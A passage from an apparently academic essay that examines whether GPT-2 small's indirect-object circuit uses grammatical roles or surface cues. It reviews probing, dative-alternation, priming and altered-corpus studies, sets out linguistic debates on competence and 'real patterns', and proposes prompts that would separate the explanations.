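A deeper limitation is that the researchers disabled the neurons before retraining the model on the questions. A drop in performance therefore shows that the neurons help a model learn to answer questions about roles, but not that the model used them to predict the next word, which is what GPT-2 small does in the indirect-object task.

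### What researchers have looked at

Studies of participant roles are a small part of a literature that mostly reports success. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in transformers, published up to July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. The reviewers warn that journals and conferences favour positive results, but still conclude that transformers encode a substantial amount of syntax.

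On BLiMP, which tests models' behavior, median accuracy is above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for argument structure. Probing studies, however, report success about equally often across areas of grammar. Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that a successful probe is not a reliable measure of how well a model uses syntax.

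The evidence in the review is also narrow. English is the only language in 69% of the articles, and BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. Researchers have studied phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning much less than parts of speech, agreement and sentence structure. Only 19% of the studies intervene on a model, as the work on agreement and filler-gap dependencies did.

### From readable to used

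Suppose a probe avoided all these problems. It could detect from GPT-2 small's activations at the second "John" whether John was the subject of "gave", even in sentences where the subject was neither the repeated name nor the most recent one. The circuit might still not use that information.

Whether an S-inhibition head would respond to it depends on the head's query $q$ at the final "to" and its key at "John". The key is $W_Kx$, where $x$ is the activation vector at "John" and $W_K$ is a matrix fixed by training. Let $v$ be the direction along which the probe reads subjecthood. Leaving out scaling and normalization, moving the activity at "John" by an amount $\alpha$ along $v$ changes the head's score for that token by

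$$q\cdot W_K(x+\alpha v)-q\cdot W_Kx=\alpha\,(q\cdot W_Kv)$$

If $q\cdot W_Kv$ is close to zero, the head attends to "John" about as strongly whether or not the activations mark it as a subject. The model could use the subject information for another purpose, such as making the next verb agree, or the information could be a by-product of something else the model computes.

A large value would be more interesting, because the head could then respond to the mark. But training chooses $v$ to predict a label, so $v$ may mix subjecthood with anything that accompanies it in the training sentences, such as coming just before a verb. Makelov and colleagues showed that intervening on a direction can change the model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. A failed probe would also be inconclusive, since GPT-2 small might represent subjects in a form that a linear probe can't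 detect.

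## Evidence from verbs of giving and from altered training text

The indirect-object task never requires a model to use the verb, because no template contains a verb that would change the answer. The original templates contain only "give" and "say", always followed by "to". When GPT-2 small has to predict the missing name, the words "John gave a drink to" already determine what kind of participant comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between two names. It could make the same choice after "John lost a game to", where Mary wins the game and receives nothing.

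In other English sentences the verb does matter. Linguists call the choice between "gave a drink to Mary" (the prepositional form) and "gave Mary a drink" (the double-object form) the dative alternation. Many verbs don't allow both. "John donated a painting to the museum" is fine, but "John donated the museum a painting" sounds wrong to most speakers, and the double-object form usually sounds wrong with "explain" and "say" too. "Cost" takes only the double-object form, so "The mistake cost Mary her job" has no version with "to". Only one of the two verbs in the IOI templates allows both forms, but the templates use the prepositional form, which works with either verb.

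A model that has learned how these verbs are used should assign a high probability to a recipient right after "gave" and a low one right after "donated". The logit difference can't measure this, because the verb affects "Mary" and "John" alike. Researchers who study the alternation therefore compare two sentences with the same participants in different orders.

### Preferences for 200 verbs

For *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models*, Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues (2020) combined 200 verbs with five kinds of recipient and five things to give, making 5,000 pairs of sentences such as "Ava gave him a book" and "Ava gave a book to him". They collected 50,136 judgements from 1,011 people, who moved a slider towards the version they preferred.

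Linguists had sorted these verbs into 100 that alternate and 100 that don't, but the ratings for the two groups overlapped and formed a continuum. Other properties of the sentence could matter more than the verb. People accepted a supposedly non-alternating verb with a short recipient such as "him" more readily than an alternating verb with a long one such as "a man from work".

A model's preference is the difference between the log probabilities it gives the two versions. Across the 200 verbs, GPT-2 Large's preferences correlated with human preferences at 0.73, while two random halves of the human data correlated with each other at 0.95. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) reports a recomputed correlation of 0.59 for GPT-2 small on 155 of the verbs. GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers found the IOI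 circuit, has therefore learned a fair amount about which verbs take which form, even though no class of heads in the circuit attends mainly to the verb.

Hawkins and colleagues also took 2,206 sentences from recorded conversations and tested whether models could predict which form the speaker had used. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Large were both right about 93.5% of the time. A simple model based on counts of five-word sequences reached 80%, so much of what determines the choice is visible in nearby words.

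The researchers could then predict the human ratings from the models' internal activity as soon as the model had read the verb, and more accurately after the next phrase, but the information faded towards the end of the sentence. This makes sense, because the form has been chosen by then. The gap in an IOI prompt also comes after that choice, so the heads at the final "to" may have little of this information available.

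### Priming one sentence with another

People who have just read a double-object sentence are more likely to produce another one, even with different words. Psychologists call this structural priming and treat it as evidence that people represent a sentence's structure separately from its words. In *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) measured it in language models. If $T_X$ is a target sentence with structure $X$, and $P_X$ and $P_Y$ are two versions of an earlier sentence, one with the same structure and one with the alternative, the priming effect is

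$$\log P(T_X\mid P_X)-\log P(T_X\mid P_Y)$$

The earlier sentence and the target shared no words, so repeating "to" couldn't explain an effect. For example, "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" might precede "The professor sent the tea to the band".

GPT-2 Large showed priming for both forms. The matching structure made the target more probable in 72.1% of double-object pairs and 65.4% of prepositional pairs. GPT-2 small showed priming only for the double-object form. Because the IOI templates use the prepositional form, this result counts against attributing a general representation of giving to GPT-2 small.

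Even in GPT-2 Large, priming depended on meaning. After nonsensical sentences such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the effect shrank for double-object targets and turned negative for prepositional ones, whereas people still show priming after such sentences. But the effect stayed positive when Sinclair and colleagues lengthened one of the noun phrases, as in "the awful tea from Spain", so the model wasn't just matching a fixed sequence of word classes.

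The double-object form has two noun phrases after the verb, and the prepositional form has a noun phrase followed by a prepositional phrase. A model could carry either pattern over to the next sentence without representing who receives the tea. "A pilot drove a car to a lake" has the prepositional pattern but no recipient, so comparing its effect with that of a sentence about giving would show how much the recipient role contributes.

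### Learning what not to say

Language models train on text that rarely marks sentences such as "donated the museum a painting" as mistakes. Linguists have two main proposals for how people learn such restrictions from correct sentences alone. According to the entrenchment account, hearing a verb often, in any construction, makes speakers reluctant to use it in new ones. According to the statistical preemption account, speakers must hear a specific competing construction used instead. A learner who keeps hearing "donated a painting to the museum" where "donated the museum a painting" would have worked as well concludes that speakers avoid the double-object form with "donate".

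Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested the two accounts on 14 models with 80 dative verbs and 40 verbs from other alternations. Their measure uses surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, which is high for words the model doesn't expect. For each verb, they subtracted the average surprisal per word of the usual form from that of the unusual form:

$$\Delta S=\bar S(\text{unusual})-\bar S(\text{usual})$$

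Before running any model, they used the British National Corpus to sort the verbs by how strongly one form dominates. In GPT-2 small, $\Delta S$ averaged 1.53 bits per word for dative verbs with at least 80% of their uses in one form, such as "donate", 0.74 for those with 55–79%, and 0.29 for those with a near-equal split, such as "give". For two eight-word sentences, a difference of 1.53 makes the unusual form about 5,000 times less probable, while 0.29 makes it about five times less probable. The scores correlated with human ratings at 0.61 in GPT-2 small and 0.79 in Llama-2 7B. The correlation was 0.41 for a model based on counts of five-word sequences, so local word sequences explain only part of the pattern.

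To separate preemption from entrenchment, Guo and colleagues scored each verb by the share of its uses that have the usual form:

$$\text{preemption}(v)=\frac{f_{\text{usual}}+1}{f_{\text{usual}}+f_{\text{unusual}}+2}$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the verb occurs in each form. A verb with 98 prepositional uses and no double-object ones scores 0.99. This share predicted $\Delta S$ well when the researchers controlled for the verb's total frequency (a partial correlation of 0.72), while total frequency predicted little when they controlled for the share (0.24). Human ratings followed the same pattern, with partial correlations of 0.58 and 0.12.

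They also compared 20 verbs that have a dominant competing form with 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. In Llama-2 7B, $\Delta S$ was 2.36 for the first group and 0.91 for the second. This difference counts against entrenchment, but it supports preemption less strongly than they suggest. Verbs in the first group have at least 60% of their relevant uses in one form, while most verbs in the second presumably have no more than 45% in any form, so any model that learns which word order usually follows which verb would show the same gap.

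The most direct evidence comes from changing the frequencies. Guo and colleagues further trained GPT-2 small on 5,000 generated sentences per condition, with five random seeds, and measured how $\Delta S$ changed for ten verbs with a moderate preference for the prepositional form.

| Further training | Change in ΔS (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Prepositional form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
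| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Double-object form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Ten other verbs, balanced sentences | +0.03 |

The frequency of the competing form therefore has a causal effect on which sentences the model treats as acceptable, at least when researchers change that frequency after the original training. Guo and colleagues give more weight to the asymmetry between +0.73 and −0.29. They argue that an established form should suppress a competing form more than extra examples of the competing form can undo. But they concede that the original training text may already favour the prepositional form for these verbs, in which case the first condition strengthens an existing bias and the third works against it.

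The third condition is also odd, and neither explanation obviously accounts for it. If "moderate" means 55–79% prepositional, tripling the double-object form would raise it to between 44% and 71% of uses. For most such verbs, that shift is at least as large as the shift from making the two forms equally common, yet the effect was smaller.

The study contains several errors about other people's work. It describes the slider ratings from 1,011 people as forced choices by 500, credits its central comparison to an unrelated article about judging frequency and duration, and says that the 2025 study by Yao and colleagues had no reversed condition, although it had one. These errors don't affect the measurements, but they are a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the finer details.

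Preemption could involve knowledge of argument structure. To notice that one form is being used instead of the other, a learner has to recognise that both would describe the same event, in which the museum receives the painting. The preemption score only counts how often a verb occurs in each form, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it is a proxy for competition between two forms with the same meaning. GPT-2 small could have learnt that "donated" is normally followed by the name of a thing and then "to", without learning what happens to that thing.

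### Training text without datives

Yao and colleagues changed the text before training instead of adding to it afterwards. They trained models about the size of GPT-2 small on about 88 million words from a corpus meant to resemble the language a child encounters. They used three random seeds for each version of the text.

English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first. "She gave it to the boy who signed up for class" is natural, whereas "She gave the boy who signed up for class it" is not. If models learn this only from dative sentences, removing those sentences should remove the preference. The researchers found the datives with an automatic parser and made four altered versions of the text:

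- In the balanced version, every dative appeared in both forms, so the datives favoured neither order.
- In the reversed version, every dative appeared in the form that the original writer or speaker hadn't used.
- Another version contained no datives.
- The strictest version also left out other sentences in which two phrases follow the verb, such as "sprayed the paint on the wall".

The researchers checked 4,000 supposedly non-dative sentences by hand and found one dative, which suggests that about 2,250 remained in the whole text. They added about as many reversed datives to the balanced and dative-free versions to cancel out the remaining ones.

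They then tested every model on 2,000 pairs of dative sentences. A negative length figure in the table means the model favours the double-object form when the recipient is shorter than the thing given. A positive animacy figure means it favours that form when the recipient is a living being and the thing given isn't. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Training text | Correlation with length | Length effect | Animacy effect |
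|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | −0.43 | −0.174* | 0.065 |
| Balanced datives | −0.33 | −0.081* | 0.032 |
| Reversed datives | 0.03 | −0.012 | −0.036 |
| No datives | −0.24 | −0.048* | −0.007 |
| No datives or similar sentences | −0.22 | −0.056* | −0.035 |

The preference for putting short phrases first weakened when the training text had no datives, but it didn't disappear. Even training on the reversed version only neutralised it, perhaps because the rest of the text counteracted the altered sentences. A model that had only memorised dative sentences would have had no preference in the last two rows, so this is evidence of generalisation.

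The length preference isn't evidence of a recipient role, though, because "put the shorter phrase first" applies to any two phrases. Yao and colleagues showed where the preference comes from by reordering every sentence in the strictest version of the text. The length effect was −0.064 when shorter phrases always came first, −0.017 when the order was random, and 0.010 when longer phrases came first. It reversed to 0.055 when longer phrases came first and each phrase also ended with its main word. None of these models was trained on ordinary dative sentences, yet their preferences in datives followed the phrase order in their training text. Poor learning on strange text doesn't explain this, since the models trained on longer-first text predicted their own text better than the random-order models did but had a weaker preference for short phrases first.

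Animacy would have been more relevant to the recipient rule, because recipients are usually people. The recipient was animate in 95.1% of the double-object test sentences and 71% of the prepositional ones. But animacy had no significant overall effect in any of these models, including the one trained on unaltered text. Its effect depended on the verb. With an animate recipient, models preferred the prepositional form for "leave" ("leave it to me") but the double-object form for "write" ("write me a letter").

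Some of these verb-specific preferences looked similar in the models trained without datives. Such a model had almost no examples of "write" with a recipient, so it must have learned the difference between "write" and "leave" from their other uses. Yao and colleagues leave open whether those uses reveal something about what each verb means or only which words tend to follow it.

### A verb the model has seen once

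Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, studied verbs that appear in only one of the two dative forms in a model's training text. They trained very small models, with 8.4 million parameters, on 4.21 million words of speech addressed to children, which contained 26 such verbs. Linguists class 12 of these verbs, such as "deliver", as alternating and 14, such as "say", as non-alternating.

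The models scored the unseen form relatively higher for verbs that alternate than for verbs that don't. Both "deliver" and "say" appeared only with "to" in the training text, yet the models scored "delivered them the box" relatively higher than "said me hello". A model that had learned only which form each verb appeared in should treat the two groups alike, so the distinction must come from something else, perhaps the resemblance between "deliver" and verbs such as "bring". Of all the results on datives, this comes closest to showing knowledge of a class of giving verbs.

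Misra and Kim probably overestimate the size of this effect, because they trained models with many different settings and chose the final settings partly by how well the models separated these two groups of verbs. They confirmed the result on five training runs with those settings, but 26 verbs is a small sample.

Their main experiment used an invented verb. It works as follows:

1. The researchers add "pilked" to the model's vocabulary with a random vector.
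2. The model reads one example, such as "Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants", after a sentence that sets the scene.
3. Training adjusts the vector for "pilked" and nothing else.
4. The researchers measure how probable the model finds natural sentences in which "pilked" replaces the verb in the other form, such as "I pilked you a present".

The rest of the model stays fixed, so anything it does with "pilked" in the new form must draw on what it had already learnt. The models generalised more from the double-object to the prepositional form than the reverse, as three-year-olds do. But the comparison uses different test sentences for each direction, 95 prepositional and 160 double-object, so part of the asymmetry could be because the prepositional sentences are easier to predict.

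A second comparison avoids this problem by using the same double-object test sentences throughout. According to the study's main text, models did better on them after one prepositional example than after one double-object example, again like children, though a figure caption gives the opposite result. If the main text is right, a higher score can't simply mean that the model has learnt which form "pilked" takes. One example also teaches the model that "pilked" is a past-tense verb, which helps in either form.

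Misra and Kim then varied the example sentence across 756 combinations of features in each form. Generalisation was strongest when the example put short, definite or already mentioned phrases first, as is usual, and described an inanimate thing going to a living recipient. They connect this with preemption. If "pilked" occurs with "to" in a sentence where a speaker would normally choose the double-object form, the learner has some reason to think the verb doesn't allow that form.

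The features of the phrase right after the verb had about three times the effect of the other phrase's, whether that phrase was the recipient or the thing given. After a double-object example, the recipient had the larger effect (0.120 against 0.037). After a prepositional example, the thing given did (0.154 against 0.046). A learner that organised new verbs around their recipients should have given the recipient more weight in both forms.

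One part of the result does fit an explanation based on roles. The researchers compared 128 ways of scoring the example sentences. In the one that best predicted generalisation, a living recipient is the expected case in both forms, even though the recipient's position changes. They didn't isolate the contribution of animacy in that comparison. In a separate test with double-object sentences, the animacy of the thing given made no significant difference.

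### Where the recipient is never in doubt

Models could get most of these preferences from a few facts about word order. Short phrases tend to come first, people tend to come before things in the double-object form, and particular verbs tend to precede particular patterns. The last of these is knowledge about verbs, and it goes beyond anything the IOI circuit uses. But argument structure includes both how a verb's participants appear in a sentence and who they are, and this knowledge covers only the first.

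Datives are poorly suited to testing that second half because the recipient always follows the verb. The 200 verbs vary in whether "Mary" comes before or after "a drink", but the subject is never the recipient, as it is with "receive" or "take". A model could learn the preferred word order for every dative verb and still process "John received a drink from" the same way as "John gave a drink to", and the human ratings, priming scores and altered corpora would not reveal this.

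## Whether simple token operations can amount to grammatical knowledge

Even a complete description of how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" wouldn't settle whether the model has grammatical knowledge. Some linguists would say operations on tokens can't amount to such knowledge, however well they work. Others would say these operations can, if they distinguish between sentences in the way the grammar does. The two groups would therefore disagree about what an experiment would have to find to show that the model has grammatical knowledge.

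### The argument from simple operations

The argument that the indirect-object circuit is shallow is short:

1. The circuit matches a name with its earlier copy, turns attention away from that copy, and copies the other name.
2. None of these steps refers to a subject, a verb or a recipient.
3. Therefore the circuit doesn't use grammar.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, though the premises fit the circuit as published in 2022 and have some support from the fact that many of its heads also work on random tokens. A computer adds numbers with logic gates, yet no gate refers to a number. Each gate only turns on-off signals into another on-off signal. Finding out whether the gates add requires looking at how the outputs of the whole arrangement depend on its inputs.

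The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B is a closer example. Its steps are no more complex than matching and copying names, yet the verb agrees with the subject even when misleading nouns come between them. Anyone who dismisses the indirect-object circuit because its steps are simple would have to dismiss this one too.

So the reply to the argument is that what matters is which distinctions between sentences the whole mechanism respects. For a sentence $s$, let $R(s)$ be the grammatical fact in question, such as who is the subject of the last clause. Let $C(s)$ be the surface facts, such as which name repeats and which came last, and let $f(s)$ be the name that the model excludes. The grammatical and the surface explanations then claim, respectively, that

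$$f(s)=g(R(s))\qquad\text{or}\qquad f(s)=h(C(s))$$

for some functions $g$ and $h$. In the 15 original templates the repeated name is always the subject, so both claims can be true of the same model. The number or simplicity of the steps inside $f$ has no bearing on which claim holds for other sentences.

### Three levels of description

David Marr, who studied vision, proposed that researchers describe any system that processes information at three levels.

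| Level | What it describes | In the indirect-object task |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the system computes, and why | Exclude the repeated name, or the latest name, or the subject, or the giver |
| Algorithmic | The representations and steps it uses | Find the earlier "John", encode his place, turn attention away from it, copy "Mary" |
| Implementational | What physically carries out the steps | In a model, the weights and activations of particular attention heads |

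The argument from simple operations draws a conclusion about the computational level from a description at the algorithmic level. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) quote Marr's warning against this kind of mistake: nobody can understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

The reply to the argument from simple operations works only if the description of the algorithm is incomplete, because a complete one would settle what the system computes. If the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" only because the name is a repeat, then the model follows a surface rule, and describing it at a higher level won't make that rule grammatical. The published description is incomplete because nobody has established what makes those heads attend to the second "John".

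Inference in the other direction is also unsafe, because two systems can compute the same thing by different steps. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), a reply to commentaries on the article, discusses an example from Resnik, one of the critics. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation, so success at the same task doesn't imply the same mechanism. Resnik uses the example against treating language models as models of human sentence processing. It has less force against the claim that a language model tracks subjects, since sharks do find prey, even though their method differs from that of dolphins.

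### Competence, performance and errors

GPT-2 small sometimes gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary", especially when an extra sentence repeats "Mary". Whether such errors count against grammatical knowledge depends on Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is what they do with it on a given occasion, when memory, attention and other things also affect the result.

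Subject-verb agreement shows why linguists distinguish knowing a rule from always following it. Futrell and Mahowald report that people choose the right verb 85% of the time in a set of sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are". Nobody concludes from the errors that English speakers lack the agreement rule. On similar sentences, GPT-2 always preferred the right verb when the subject was plural and did so 79% of the time when it was singular. By the same standard, GPT-2's errors alone don't show that it lacks the rule.

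A model's probabilities also reflect more than grammar. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$. The ungrammatical string is roughly 64 times as probable because the grammatical one uses rarer words. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in one respect, as in the studies of agreement.

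Fox and Katzir, two linguists whose objection Futrell and Mahowald discuss, would not make this allowance for models. They hold that people have an error-free competence beneath their imperfect performance, whereas a neural network has only the imperfect performance. Futrell and Mahowald reply that the distinction does apply to networks, for example between the information in a model's word vectors and a simple decoder's success in extracting it. This is the weaker of their two replies, because the decoder's success is little evidence of how well the model uses grammar. They also reply that researchers observe only performance in people too, including their judgements of which sentences sound right. Linguists infer competence because it explains those observations well, and they could make the same inference about a network.

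That seems right, but if every counterexample can be blamed on performance, the claim that a model knows some grammar has no content. Icelandic provides a case where this excuse doesn't work. Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson (2026), in *Linguistics should not stop worrying about languages other than English*, describe a test of gender agreement within noun phrases. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones, and the researchers found no counterexamples to the pattern in a large Icelandic corpus. The best of the language models, which were state of the art in 2024, reached 57% accuracy, and almost all the others scored below chance. Low accuracy on a pattern that speakers almost never get wrong is good evidence that those models hadn't learnt it, though newer models may have.

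The indirect-object errors are harder to classify. Distractors occasionally mislead Pythia-1B about agreement too, but those errors can be considered lapses because the model follows the subject in so many sentences where a surface rule would fail. We lack equivalent evidence for GPT-2 small, because surface rules also give the right answer on the prompts it gets right. Its errors may be lapses from the subject rule or the result of a surface rule applied to conflicting cues.

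### Strings, rules and use

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, reject the whole line of research. They describe human language as a mental system that recursively builds hierarchical structures, which determine what sentences mean. Language models assign probabilities to strings of words, which the commentary calls "flattened". The commentary compares these models with Andrey Markov's 1913 analysis of the sequence of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. On this view, no score on the indirect-object task could show that a model has a grammar.

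Futrell and Mahowald use the term "String Statistics Strawman" for the view that a system trained on strings can represent only strings. They accept that models learn from strings and that early statistical models captured little grammar, but they reject this view. Children also learn from a stream of sound, without being shown syntax trees. A probabilistic model can also represent hierarchy. For example, a probabilistic context-free grammar builds trees from explicit rules and gives each rule a probability.

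In an experiment that Futrell and Mahowald cite, Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text in which every subject stood right next to its verb. Agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun fitted this text equally well. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is" over "The key to the cabinets are". Learning from strings can therefore produce a preference for the structural rule, agreement with the subject, even when the training text doesn't require it. This doesn't show that GPT-2 small has such a rule for givers and recipients.

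Bolhuis and colleagues also argue that models learn "impossible" languages, with rules that no human language has, as easily as real ones. The evidence is disputed. In one study, models with GPT-2's architecture learnt English faster than altered versions of it, including one with a marker exactly four tokens away from the verb. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2026) object that several versions were almost as easy as English, and that the hardest consisted of randomly shuffled words, which leave nothing to learn. Futrell and Mahowald answer that all the altered versions were harder, and that people in an earlier experiment learnt an impossible variant of Italian about as well as the real language. Either way, the result concerns how closely models resemble human learners. A model that could also learn an impossible language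 might still use subjects when it processes English.

Futrell and Mahowald argue in the target article that grammatical structure is a "real pattern", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An alien physicist might predict people's movements atom by atom without the concept of wanting coffee, but would miss a much simpler way of predicting who walks into a coffee shop. Futrell and Mahowald think the concept of "subject" can likewise be indispensable for predicting what a model does, even if it corresponds only roughly to anything inside the model. They add in their reply that anyone who requires a circuit that computes a grammatical function exactly won't find one in a brain either.

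Applied strictly, this standard supports a less favorable view of the indirect-object circuit than its authors' tone suggests. The concept of a subject is useful only if it predicts answers that the surface descriptions get wrong, and the original templates contain no such cases. Futrell and Mahowald mention the circuit alongside studies of agreement and other dependencies, and call the mechanisms found in this way strong hypotheses for how the brain represents syntactic relationships. That is premature for the indirect-object circuit, because nobody has shown that it represents a syntactic relationship.

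Their article also explains why a failed search would prove little. If researchers look inside a model for c-command, a relation between positions in a syntax tree, and don't find it, they may have used the wrong method, the model may manage without a relation that people need, or people may not need it either. The same three possibilities apply to the indirect-object circuit, since most descriptions of it don't include a "subject" signal.

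In another commentary, Ambridge (2026), who studies how children learn language, goes further and takes language models as proof that a learner can acquire a productive grammar without abstract rules or categories. He is responding to an old objection to learning grammar from which words occur together. A learner who hears "must fish", "eat fish" and "eat rabbits" might conclude that "rabbits" can go wherever "fish" goes, and say "must rabbits". Language models rarely make that mistake, even though nobody programmed them with nouns and verbs.

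This shows that researchers needn't build the categories in, but training might still produce them. Futrell and Mahowald leave open whether models learn something like the formal structures that linguists propose. The categories could also be graded rather than sharp. Futrell and Mahowald cite a study which found that BERT represents subjects by degree, with the subjects of passive sentences less subject-like than those of active transitive ones. If GPT-2 small does too, a test that allows only a yes-or-no result for each component could miss it.

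Lupyan (2025) argues in *Large language models have learned to use language* that the test of knowing a language is using it competently. He considers it self-serving to judge models by how well they fit a particular theory of grammar. Children use language in sophisticated ways before they can say whether a sentence is grammatical, so knowing a language can't require the ability to make such judgements. Asking GPT-2 small to name the subject of a sentence would be a poor test for the same reason.

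### Four criteria

The dispute suggests four things to look for. They apply to one grammatical relation at a time, because a mechanism could track subjects without tracking recipients. Stating the relation also avoids confusion, since Graichen and colleagues found in their review that studies differ even in what they mean by "syntactic knowledge."

| Criterion | What it requires | The doubt it answers |
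|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The mechanism's effect changes with the relation when the surface cues stay the same | A surface cue could explain the behavior |
| Invariance | The effect stays the same when surface cues change but the relation doesn't | The relation could be only one cue among many |
| Carry-over | Both hold for new words and constructions | The model could have memorised familiar patterns |
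| Use | Intervening on the mechanism changes the model's output as the relation predicts | The information could be present but idle |

Sensitivity and invariance follow from the two equations for $f$. If $f$ depends only on the relation $R$, changing $C$ alone should have no effect, and if it depends only on $C$, changing $R$ alone should have none. Researchers have measured part of this for GPT-2 small. An extra sentence about Mary weakens the model's preference for her name even though John is still the subject of "gave", so invariance in the strict sense fails. A test of sensitivity would have to change the subject without changing the pattern of names.

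When success on familiar sentences misleads, it is most often because the ability doesn't carry over to other sentences. Graichen and colleagues note that models often do worse on agreement and other phenomena when the words are rare or invented. But some dependence on words is compatible with grammatical knowledge. Boguraev and colleagues found stronger transfer between sentences with matching animacy, and they compare this to the "lexical boost" in people, for whom one sentence primes the structure of another more strongly when the two share words. Requiring perfect carry-over would therefore hold models to a standard that people don't meet.

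Testing the use criterion requires an intervention that could give a negative result. Futrell and Mahowald warn that an overly expressive method can find structure that isn't there. Ablation has shown that GPT-2 small uses the heads in the indirect-object circuit, but not that those heads respond to a grammatical relation.

None of the four positions comes with this list of criteria, so the next table gives the answers that seem to follow from each.

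| Position | What would be sufficient |
|---|---|
| Bolhuis and colleagues | Not even all four. The model would also have to build structures that determine meaning, and distinguish possible from impossible languages |
| Futrell and Mahowald | Sensitivity, invariance and carry-over to a high degree would make the relation a real pattern in the model's behavior. Use is needed for a claim about the mechanism |
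| Ambridge | Sensitivity, invariance and carry-over, with no need for a separate rule or category inside the model |
| Lupyan | Competent use across a wide range of sentences, whatever the mechanism |

Under the last three positions, behavior alone would be enough evidence that a model knows some grammar, but it isn't enough to classify the indirect-object circuit. GPT-2 small could pass every behavioral test with help from components outside the 26 heads, even if the circuit itself follows a surface rule. A claim about the circuit must meet all four criteria, and the intervention must be made on the heads in question, using sentences where the grammatical relation and the surface cues point to different names.

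## Experiments that would separate the explanations

The surface rules and the grammatical rules give different names for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired, so he gave a drink to". "Mary" is the repeated name, the latest name and the first name in the opening pair, so the unique-name, latest-name and position rules all give "John". But "he" refers to John, which makes John the subject and the giver, so the subject and recipient rules give "Mary".

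The table lists this prompt with others on which the rules disagree. Dots stand for "When Mary and John went to the store,". "None" means a rule selects no name, and "either" means it allows both. In the last two rows, the subject rule applies to the sentence about the drink.

| Prompt | Unique name | Latest name | Position | Subject | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| … John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary | Published |
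| Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to | None | Mary | None | Mary | Mary | Published |
| … Mary was tired, so he gave a drink to | John | John | John | Mary | Mary | Proposed |
| John, who was fond of Mary, gave a drink to | None | John | None | Mary | Mary | Proposed |
| … John's brother gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | Mary | Either | Either | Proposed |
| John gave a drink to Mary. The person who ended up with the drink was | None | John | None | Mary | Mary | Proposed |
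| John took a drink from Mary. The person who ended up with the drink was | None | John | None | Mary | John | Proposed |

In the table, only the standard prompts and the test with an extra sentence come from published work, by Wang and colleagues. The other rows and all the experiments below are proposals that nobody appears to have run on this task.

An automated research agent has written similar prompts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the heads of known circuits and let it design experiments to explain them. One of its prompts for the indirect-object task was "David and Lisa met David's friend. Lisa gave". Both names repeat, so the unique-name rule gives no answer, but Lisa is both the latest name and the subject, so the prompt doesn't separate recency from syntax. They also found signs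 that the agent had memorised the published results for at least one of their six tasks, and knowing the standard account of a circuit may make an agent a poor judge of whether that account is right.

In the "he gave" prompt, a model could avoid "John" because the name matches the gender of "he", without working out who the subject is. Replacing "he" with "his sister" keeps a masculine pronoun but makes the sister the subject, so the subject rule no longer excludes John. If GPT-2 small still avoids "John" just as strongly, gender explains the result better than syntax. "Mary was tired" also makes Mary a likely person to give a drink to, so some versions should use a neutral remark such as "Mary was early". With these controls, a preference for "John" would be evidence against both grammatical rules. If the model prefers "Mary" instead, that would be evidence that none of the three surface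 rules fully explains its behavior on its own.

### A name between the giver and the gap

The prompt "John, who was fond of Mary, gave a drink to" tests recency without repeating a name. A rule that excludes the latest name predicts "John", while a rule that excludes the subject predicts "Mary". But a model that copies the most recent name would also produce "Mary", so the test also needs a prompt with the names in reverse order, such as "Because he was fond of Mary, John gave a drink to".

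John is the subject in both prompts. Let $g$ be the part of the logit difference that favours "Mary" regardless of order, and $c$ the part that comes from suppressing the latest name. If the two parts simply add up,

$$\Delta_{\text{John first}}=g-c,\qquad \Delta_{\text{Mary first}}=g+c$$

The average of the two logit differences is $g$, and half the gap between them is $c$. If the differences were 0.8 and 2.0, for example, $g$ would be 1.4 and $c$ would be 0.6, which would mean that recency matters but something else matters more. A tendency to copy the latest name would make $c$ negative and leave $g$ unchanged. Any other rule based only on the order of the two names would also cancel out of $g$.

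A $g$ near zero would count against the subject and recipient rules. A large $g$ would show that the latest-name rule is not the whole explanation. The unique-name and position rules could not account for a large $g$, because neither name repeats. Some of $g$ could still come from the meaning of the sentence, since people tend to give drinks to those they are fond of. Using the clause "who was standing near Mary" instead avoids this. Using every pair of names in both roles cancels any general preference for one name.

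Changing the relative clause separates the strict subject rule from the graded one, which suppresses the subjects of all recent clauses to some extent. In "John, whom Mary was fond of, gave a drink to", Mary is still the latest name, but she is now the subject of the relative clause. The graded rule therefore predicts a weaker preference for "Mary" than in "John, who was fond of Mary, gave a drink to", while the strict rule predicts no change.

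The researchers should also run all these prompts after the usual opening clause, so that both names repeat. GPT-2 small might use the subject only when no name repeats.

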